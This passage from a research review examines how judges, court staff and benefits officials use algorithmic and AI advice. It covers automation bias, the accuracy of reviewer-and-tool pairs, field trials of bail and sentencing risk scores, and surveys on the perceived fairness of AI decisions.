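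Court staff might resist bad advice better than these students did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence of it. Several of the other studies hired online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result.

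But disagreeing with AI takes effort even for experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Correcting a draft takes extra effort in most offices, because an official who departs from it has to write a replacement.

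### An accurate pair that passes most errors

The combined accuracy of a tool and its reviewer depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of the tool's advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice that reviewers accept, and *c* the share of wrong advice that they catch. If the question has only two answers, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so:

accuracy of the pair = a × r + (1 − a) × c

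Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to advise reviewers on whether a claimant owes money. The advice is right 95 per cent of the time. Reviewers accept 98 per cent of the right advice and catch 40 per cent of the wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the tool is right in 950, and reviewers accept 931 of these and wrongly overturn 19. The tool is wrong in the other 50, and reviewers catch 20 of these and approve 30. Together, the tool and the reviewers are right in 951 cases, or 95.1 per cent.

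In 1,000 cases, a reviewer who works alone and is right 90 per cent of the time would make 100 mistakes, and the tool alone would make 50. Reviewers who use the tool approve 60 per cent of its mistakes, which leaves 30, and add 19 of their own, for a total of 49. The agency could truthfully announce that it had halved its errors, but the pair makes only one fewer mistake than the tool alone. If reviewers caught less than 38 per cent of the tool's mistakes and still added 19, they would make the results worse.

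The balance also shifts as the tool improves. In the next table, the reviewers' behaviour stays the same and only the accuracy of the advice changes.

| Advice that is right | Tool's errors approved, per 1,000 cases | Right advice overturned, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 16 | 86.4% |
| 90% | 60 | 18 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 30 | 19 | 95.1% |
| 99% | 6 | 20 | 97.4% |

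A reviewer using the weakest tool does worse than the reviewer alone. A reviewer using the best tool does worse than the tool alone, because reviewers overturn more good advice than bad. In practice, reviewers' behaviour would probably change too. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to oversee it.

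An agency cannot work out these numbers from its override rate. In the example, reviewers depart from the advice in 39 of 1,000 cases, and nearly half of these departures are mistakes. To find that out, the agency would need a set of files with known answers, like the one from the Los Angeles audit.

Average accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. A lone reviewer's 100 mistakes may affect all sorts of people, such as those whose files came up late in the day. The 30 mistakes that remain after review may all affect claimants in the same position, such as people whose friends repaid a loan. Those claimants could be worse off with the pair than with the lone reviewer, even though the average claimant is better off.

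Other experiments suggest that even the pair's tiny advantage over its tool is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though a pair can fall short of that standard and still beat an unaided person. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise in creative work. They were also more likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI.

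In Los Angeles, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues would predict that the students would reduce its accuracy, because the assistant alone outperformed the unaided students on all seven. The margins were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the students and the software made different mistakes. The design of the tool may explain some of the difference from the earlier findings. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate assistants that can quote from a file.

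### Quotations and fluent explanations

Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation gives the reviewer more reasons to agree but doesn't make those reasons easier to check.

A citation works differently because it makes checking easier. If the assistant states that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and links to page 2 of the complaint, the reviewer can confirm in seconds that the date appears there. Without the link, the reviewer would have to search the file. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a similar conclusion from Stanford researchers that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise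 the output.

Earlier trials with law students are consistent with this account, although they did not test it directly. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 students drafting assignments. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary, access to GPT-4 made the students much faster, with little or no change in the quality of their work. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI help with reading legal complaints on 206 students. When AI highlighted passages in the complaint, the students finished 30 per cent faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries made no difference to speed or quality.

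Highlighting leads the reader to the relevant words in the original. A careful reader still has to compare a summary with the original, which may be why the summaries saved no time. Neither trial shows how often students would have accepted a wrong highlight or summary. The Los Angeles trial had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

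Legal AI tools have improved since the early trials. In a later trial described in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, upper-level law students were given either a system that draws on legal sources, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, or no AI. The article's writer, who was one of the trial's authors, thinks the evidence on whether AI helps lawyers is beginning to turn decisively in its favour. This evidence concerns how well people perform legal tasks with AI, not how well they catch its mistakes when deciding someone else's case.

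Citations would do little to help the claimant with the repaid loan. A similar assistant at the benefits agency could quote her bank record exactly, and an official who checked the quotation might become more confident in the wrong conclusion. A citation also cannot prove that something is missing from a file. If the assistant reports that no document shows a loan, the official can verify this only by reading the whole file.

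### Reliance that grows with use

The Los Angeles students who had the assistant used it for only one session. Court staff would use it every working day, and a long run of good advice might make them less careful. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, direct answers or both. He later wrote that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the system were less able to detect even obvious errors in its guidance.

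The Default Assistant begins each item with a direct answer, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". A court could instead show staff the quotations first and reveal the recommendation only after they had recorded their own answer. Staff would still spend less time searching, but they would probably save less time overall. Nobody has tested this version on default judgments, and Spatola's participants were not deciding legal cases, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

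Time pressure could make matters worse. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant, half of them with a 30-second limit per puzzle. The limit generally reduced their accuracy, but they still relied heavily on the assistant. Staff with four minutes for 55 pages are most in need of a recommendation, but they may likewise have little time to question it.

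### Bias in the advice and in its use

A reviewer can correct biased advice only if the bias is visible in the case at hand, which it often is not. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five language models pairs of invented cases that differed in a single detail. In an employment discrimination case, the models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation when the employer was a prestigious company. Liu's benchmark for people was 3 times, so most of the models were less biased than people in this test. The models were at least as biased as people in another test, where they rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people.

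The study was small, with ten valid runs per question where the models did not refuse, and the human figures came from earlier research by others. Its most worrying result is that awards from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranged from 20 million to 325 million dollars across runs of the discrimination case. A judge normally sees one output and would not know that another run might have suggested a very different sum.

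Narrow factual questions leave less room for such effects. When Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that people associate with different races and genders, the assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They did not test other details that could reveal a person's background, such as addresses or spending patterns.

Reviewers can introduce bias even when the advice has none, by accepting it for some people and rejecting it for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" and tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert, but in one experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal,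 in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. Where selective adherence does occur, an office could have a reasonable overall override rate and still protect some groups much less than others from the tool's errors.

### Trials with serving officials and judges

Randomised trials with people who decide real cases are rare, apart from research on judges' responses to risk scores, which *Man and machine* (2026) reviews. Two trials from 2026 tested language models as assistants, with different results.

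Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends one or both of them questions. The AI tool in the study suggests topics and drafts the questions, which helps with the kind of exchange that the claimant in the overpayment case never had. The adjudicators handled ten past claims a week, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. The agency's quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the adjudicators had written with the tool.

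All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time. On average it saved four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the quality reviewers showed no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without it. In complex cases, the adjudicators spent the saved time editing the draft. Two adjudicators said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers did, however, strongly prefer these two adjudicators' questionnaires when they had used the tool, and the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. This suggests that the tool may help weaker or newer staff, but the evidence comes from only two people.

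Quality reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and the originals in 31 per cent. But adjudicators in the trial who worked without the tool also beat the originals, by 56 per cent to 26, so a comparison with the originals alone would have made the tool look better. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, and they had no backlog and knew that someone would assess their work. The unaided students in Los Angeles likewise rejected more bad claims than the court had. Both results raise the possibility that more time and a checklist would achieve some of what agencies hope to get from AI.

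The adjudicators sent 22 per cent of the drafts unedited and discarded only 1 per cent. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the adjudicators neither over-relied on the tool nor ignored it, and reviewers did prefer the edited drafts to the originals. However, editing rates do not measure over-reliance, because an unedited draft may be good, and an adjudicator may correct the wording of five questions without noticing that the draft lacks the one that would have decided the claim.

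*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the other trial, was far larger and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments and cites the passages it uses, along with training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges in the first group submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 in the second.

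The researchers estimate that a district in which about 20 per cent of judges had the tool and the specific training resolved 6.3 per cent more cases a year than it would have without them. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise, and the judges did not report working longer hours. Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality, because many people with a good case never appeal. The researchers will not know for years how many judgments higher courts reverse.

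The 6.3 per cent figure warrants some caution. Pakistan publishes its case figures by district, so the researchers could not observe whether the judges who used JudgeGPT were the ones resolving more cases. If those judges produced the whole increase and had average caseloads, each would have resolved about 30 per cent more cases, which seems a lot for a research and drafting aid. The general courses began only in 2025, after the last available case figures, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the training. Participation was also voluntary, and judges who did not sign up might have benefited less.

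In the chat logs, nearly 60 per cent of the judges' prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted help with the text. Another fifth asked the chatbot to do something closer to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasons with little input from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues did not measure how often judges accepted a wrong answer.

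## Field studies of judges and officials who receive algorithmic advice

The trial in Pakistan measured how often judges used a chatbot, but not how often it misled them. To measure that in real cases, researchers need a record of the advice, the judge's decision and a later event that shows which decisions were mistaken. American criminal courts can supply all three. Many give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge makes the final decision, and court and police records later show what released defendants did. Most field evidence on algorithmic advice therefore concerns bail, sentencing and parole.

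The tools are mostly old and simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges see when they decide on bail, adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one crime-prediction tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, and Pennsylvania's parole board uses it.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

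Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what judges do with its advice. A favorable result on one does not guarantee a favorable result on the others. For example, a tool that predicts better than judges will not change their decisions if they ignore it.

The tool and the judge also have different information. Both have the recorded facts, such as age, charges and past convictions, but only the judge sees unrecorded ones, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo. The judge is also influenced by noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, which can change a prediction without improving it. Ideally, advice would reduce the effect of noise while the judge continued to notice what the data leave out. Even a judge who predicts correctly may weigh other aims, such as punishment, when making the decision.

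In the overpayment case, the repaid loan becomes a fact that only the official sees once the official asks the claimant about the deposit.

Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts reoffending by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A review of six tools used before trial found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools ranked roughly three in ten pairs in the wrong order. A review of nine sentencing tools found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

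AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool that reported double everyone's true risk would have the same AUC as one that reported it correctly, and few studies check whether predicted risks match actual outcomes. Many studies also count new arrests as new crimes, although arrests depend partly on where the police look. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome measure.

### People whom judges do not release

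Testing whether a tool predicts better than judges is harder, because researchers can observe outcomes only for people who were released, a limitation they call the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a court date. If only three of the 30 detained defendants would have missed one, the judge detained 27 people unnecessarily, but if 25 would have, the judge chose well. Researchers cannot tell which is true from data on released people with similar records, because the judge may have detained these 30 for reasons that are not in the records.

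Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behaviour of defendants whom only a lenient judge would release therefore indicates how some of those detained by a strict judge might have behaved. In a 2018 study discussed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to simulate bail decisions by an algorithm. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing detention. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges, perhaps because it copied how they usually used the recorded facts but applied it more consistently.

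In these simulations, the algorithm makes the decisions. Real judges can disregard it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the PSA's scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

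The first results cover 1,891 people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| PSA's recommendation | How the judge departed from it | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
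| Signature bond | Imposed cash bail | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | Allowed a signature bond | 56.7% (195 of 344) | 48.4% (162 of 335) |
| Either | Any departure | 30.1% (284 of 943) | 24.5% (232 of 948) |

The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 per cent after seeing it. (*Man and machine* gives 70 per cent as the rate for judges who saw the recommendation, which appears to be a mistake.) The share of people who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25 per cent in both groups, so the advice slightly changed which people had to post it but not how many.

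The printout did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Because of the selective-labels problem, the researchers could not count unnecessary bail decisions directly, but they could compare the two groups. Case numbers determined who was in which group, so each should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group received a signature bond and committed no new crime, fewer people in that group had to post bail unnecessarily. In Imai and colleagues' data, 52.4 per cent of people in the group without the printout received a signature bond and had no new crime on record, against 53.1 per cent in the group with it. The 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors about missed court dates, new crimes or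 violent crimes.

They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions alone. Nobody knows how some people would have behaved under its decisions, but the data put upper and lower limits on its errors. These limits were narrow enough to show that the PSA would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did.

The results come from one county and cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the full trial. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA printout. A judge who learned from the PSA which facts to emphasise might also have emphasised them in cases without the printout, which would hide part of the PSA's effect.

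### Whose overrides help

An average result can hide large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compares each judge with the city's algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 per cent of defendants, for example, it estimates what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates match, a judge does no worse on this test merely for overriding the algorithm to release more people. To estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, the study uses the outcomes of similar defendants whom other judges had released.

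On average, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher with the judges' overrides than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded facts. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges placed more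 importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges placed more on demographic factors such as race.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those from Dane County, where the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, because the studies differ in their tools, courts and comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. The Dane County trial also tested the threshold at which the PSA recommends cash bail. That threshold was strict, since the PSA recommended bail for 36 per cent of defendants while the judge imposed it on about 25 per cent. A tool can therefore rank people well and still recommend bail too often. A county could move the threshold, but it would first have to decide how many missed court dates bail must prevent to justify requiring it from one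 person who would have returned anyway.

### Overrides with a different purpose

In Virginia, many overrides reflected disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. From 2002, courts there used a risk score when sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences. Officials chose a cutoff meant to identify the quarter of offenders with the lowest risk. For offenders who scored below it, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to prison or jail, or in some cases a shorter jail term instead of prison.

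Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below the cutoff for recommending a lighter punishment with people who scored just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, so the difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for a lighter punishment.

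Stevenson and Doleac estimated the scheme's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after it began. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high scores, so overall incarceration did not change. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Their 2024 published version also reports no detectable gains in public safety. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, with a seemingly more favourable result. The two findings are compatible because low-risk offenders can receive shorter sentences while everyone else receives longer ones.

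Age explains much of the disagreement between judges and the score. Young people have higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated young offenders more leniently because they consider them less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' probability of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Counting each of these overrides as a prediction error would misrepresent the judges' reasons for them.

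When using their discretion, judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

### Officials with less room to depart

Polish job centres used a scoring system that left officials much less freedom. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, they used it between 2014 and 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person using a computer questionnaire, the software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined which of three profiles the person received. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people had the first profile, 65 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third. The profile was often a barrier to particular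 kinds of help, and the rules made it difficult to change.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the people affected had no right to learn how the system had assessed them, challenge the result or demand human intervention. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, eventually obtained the questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests, one of which led to a court case. Publishing this information helped people understand the system, but also helped some of them manipulate their results.

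A clerk in such a system might leave a profile unchanged despite thinking it was wrong, so a low rate of changed profiles would not show that clerks agreed with the software. The German banks in the SCHUFA case also seem to have departed from low scores very rarely.

One likely reason for the difference is that a bail judge has to make a decision with or without the PSA printout, while a Polish profile stood unless a clerk changed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the judge's involvement is constitutive and the clerk's was at most corrective.

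How difficult it is to depart from the advice probably also affects whether judges follow it. Virginia's judges had to justify a sentence in writing if it fell outside the range in the state's guidelines, and about 80 per cent of sentences fell within it. The low-risk box only widened this range, so judges could ignore its recommendation without giving a reason, and they usually did. This fits Sarra's argument that reviewers avoid departures they have to explain. The comparison is rough, because it is easier to stay within a range than to follow a single recommendation.

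Advice can also change who gets the blame for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. Judges in Virginia similarly told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

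Elections can affect how judges use algorithmic advice, even when judicial independence leaves them free to disagree with it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

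Workload may also matter, since a clerk with a queue has less time to question a score than a judge at a hearing, but none of these studies varied it. Judges at hearings also learn more about a case than they would from a file. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties where judges make their first release decision from paper files alone. These judges have fewer facts that the tool lacks than judges at hearings do, and officials in benefits offices are usually in the same position.

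### What an override rate leaves out

An agency cannot safely infer from its override rate that officials are exercising judgment, or from a high rate that they are obstructing a good tool. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched seven in ten recommendations even when the judge had not seen them, so the advice probably did not cause most of the agreement in cases where the judge had seen it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best and worst judges had similar override rates. In Virginia, some overrides protected young people from a policy that judges thought unfair, and others favoured white defendants.

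An agency could learn more by copying the Wisconsin design. Officials would decide a random tenth of cases without seeing the recommendation, and the agency would compare how often decisions matched the recommendation in those cases and in the rest. The difference would show how much the advice influences officials. To find out whether that influence helps, the agency would also have to investigate a sample of cases from both groups, partly by asking the people concerned. Requiring short written reasons for overrides would help the agency tell whether officials had new facts or different aims, though they might then override less often. Requiring reasons for agreement too could reduce this problem.

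### From risk scores to drafted decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges over-rely on risk scores, and think this should ease fears of automation bias. Their reading of the research on scores is fair, but it gives little reassurance about drafts written by language models. A judge who receives a score still has to read the police account, hear the lawyers and decide what to order. An official who receives a draft may read nothing else, and has to rewrite the draft to depart from it. These differences suggest that officials will depart from drafts less often than judges depart from scores, though none of these studies tested this.

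Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a decision-maker by giving Llama 3 the same facts that the PSA uses and asking it to choose between cash bail and release in each Dane County case. Like the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is an old model, and it could not use the police account or anything said at the hearing. A newer model with the whole file might use more of the relevant facts, but it might also respond to the kinds of noise that mislead judges.

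The methods of these studies apply more easily than their numerical results to systems that draft decisions. Researchers can compare officials who receive drafts with officials who don't, and can expect large differences between individual reviewers. Mistakes will be harder to measure, because courts record missed court dates, but lawyers can disagree about whether a decision was legally correct.

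The selective-labels problem also takes a new form in benefits agencies, which may learn that a demand was wrong only if the claimant contests it.

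## Surveys and interviews on fairness and the ability to contest

People's opinions of a procedure help predict how they will respond to it. A claimant's view of how fairly an agency treated her may affect whether she pays or fights a demand, regardless of whether the demand is correct. But these opinions are weak evidence of whether the procedure is fair, which depends on whether the agency gave notice, considered the reply and reached the right result. People who rate a procedure from the outside usually can't see any of this.

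### Human and AI judges compared

Most evidence on perceived fairness comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers vary a few details of a short story and compare readers' ratings. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia surveyed 1,710 people in September 2020, sampled to resemble the US population. Participants read about a man who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after police found marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the decision was "interpretable", meaning that anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered.

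Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale, and the gap did not differ significantly between the three kinds of case. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the reported standard error.

In the second experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30. But both features raised ratings for human judges at least as much as for algorithms, based on average ratings calculated from the paper's regression results.

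| Who decided | No hearing | Hearing | Not interpretable | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

The gap between the human and the algorithm was 0.65 points when both held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, a difference that could be due to chance. An algorithm that held a hearing scored lower than a human who did not. The gap was not statistically significant when the algorithm offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision and the human offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Offsetting could make automation more acceptable where officials decide from the file and explain little, but those officials could also earn higher ratings by holding hearings themselves.

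The experiment gives some evidence that people do not regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. However, the machine in the story was very capable. John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions.

Participants also reported what they believed about each decision-maker. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2 per cent. If this is right, the gap may shrink as people see evidence that algorithms are accurate. But the calculation relies on strong assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and participants were judging how a fictional man would feel. People might care more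 about having a voice when their own liberty or money is at stake.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 608 and 1,214 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Participants imagined themselves as litigants in an agreed divorce that either an experienced judge or an AI system would handle. In the second experiment, trust averaged 6.58 out of 9 for the judge and 5.65 for the AI, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Willingness to take the case to court averaged 8.3 out of 11 for the judge and 5.4 for the AI, a difference of a full standard deviation. The first experiment had similar results.

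Participants were reluctant to use the AI even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper. They trusted it less when the divorce involved emotional difficulties, such as a partner's mental health problems, but technical complications made no clear difference. Yalcin and colleagues did not test whether a hearing or an understandable decision would help. Their trust score combined fairness with predictability, trustworthiness and lack of bias, so it does not measure perceived fairness alone.

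These answers describe intentions, and people with a real divorce to settle may have no other court to go to. But if some did stay away, an AI court's backlog could shrink partly because people had given up on bringing cases, and its administrators might mistake this for efficiency.

The gap does not appear in every setting. *Algorithms in the court* describes mixed findings from research outside the courts, some of which suggest that the gap depends on the task. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) used a game in which players contribute to a common fund and may be penalized for breaking the rules. Players considered human and algorithmic penalties about equally fair, except that they saw a human who chose a milder penalty as fairer. Players who had seriously broken the rules preferred an algorithm when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. A penalty in a game is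 much simpler than a bail decision, but these players faced the penalties themselves.

### Adding a human reviewer

Most agencies propose that a person decide with a machine's advice. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement, which *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* did not. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated how fair decisions about bail, sentences and arbitration claims were. Some of the decisions came from a person alone, some from an algorithm alone, and some from a person who checked what an algorithm had recommended. Human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation.

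Participants may have thought that a brief check by a judge was enough, or that someone should take responsibility for the decision however long the check lasted, so they were not necessarily fooled. But the law can treat brief and thorough review differently, as the European guidelines and *Tickner* do. A survey can therefore show that the public accepts an agency's procedure, but not that its officials review anything properly. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

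The hybrid's effect varied by group, closing the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in a Dutch law journal for a seminar on this research, adds that the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among white ones. This may be because Black participants had less confidence in human judges to begin with, in which case adding a human would reassure them less.

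Other research found less consistent benefits from human involvement. In her Delft doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) tested three elements of the European right to contest automated decisions. Explanations and a way to appeal improved perceptions of fairness, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. A later study in the dissertation did find a benefit from human intervention. How fair it seemed depended on who made the decision, the type of model and the source of its data. She concludes that human intervention should not be limited to having a person make the final decision.

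Giving reasons may be a more reliable way to improve perceived fairness. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave 4,250 participants three scenarios about public decisions and found that reasons made the decisions seem fairer, whether the decision-maker was a human or a machine. This adds to the earlier findings on interpretability, which concerned how the decision-maker reached the result, not what justified it. The finding is also worrying in light of Pasquale's argument, because a language model can easily supply reasons for any decision.

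In September 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, published a survey of arbitration professionals. Both have a commercial interest in the result, because the Association offers an AI arbitrator and Jus Mundi sells AI tools to arbitration lawyers. Even an independent survey of arbitrators and lawyers could not show whether the parties felt heard.

### What people need in order to contest

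Organisations that expect to run an appeals process for algorithmic decisions tend to imagine one like those for human decisions. In its 2019 draft framework on AI ethics, the Australian government made contestability a separate principle and called for "an efficient process" for challenging an algorithm's use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed the idea. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it protects individuals. They also treated contesting an algorithm's decision as requiring the same processes as contesting a person's. They wanted the organisations making the decisions to determine what people can contest and to provide an accessible process.

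Most submissions came from universities and businesses, and Lyons and colleagues caution that the submissions do not represent the public, especially not the vulnerable communities that algorithmic decisions often affect most. Businesses that already handle complaints also have an obvious reason to want their existing processes to be considered sufficient.

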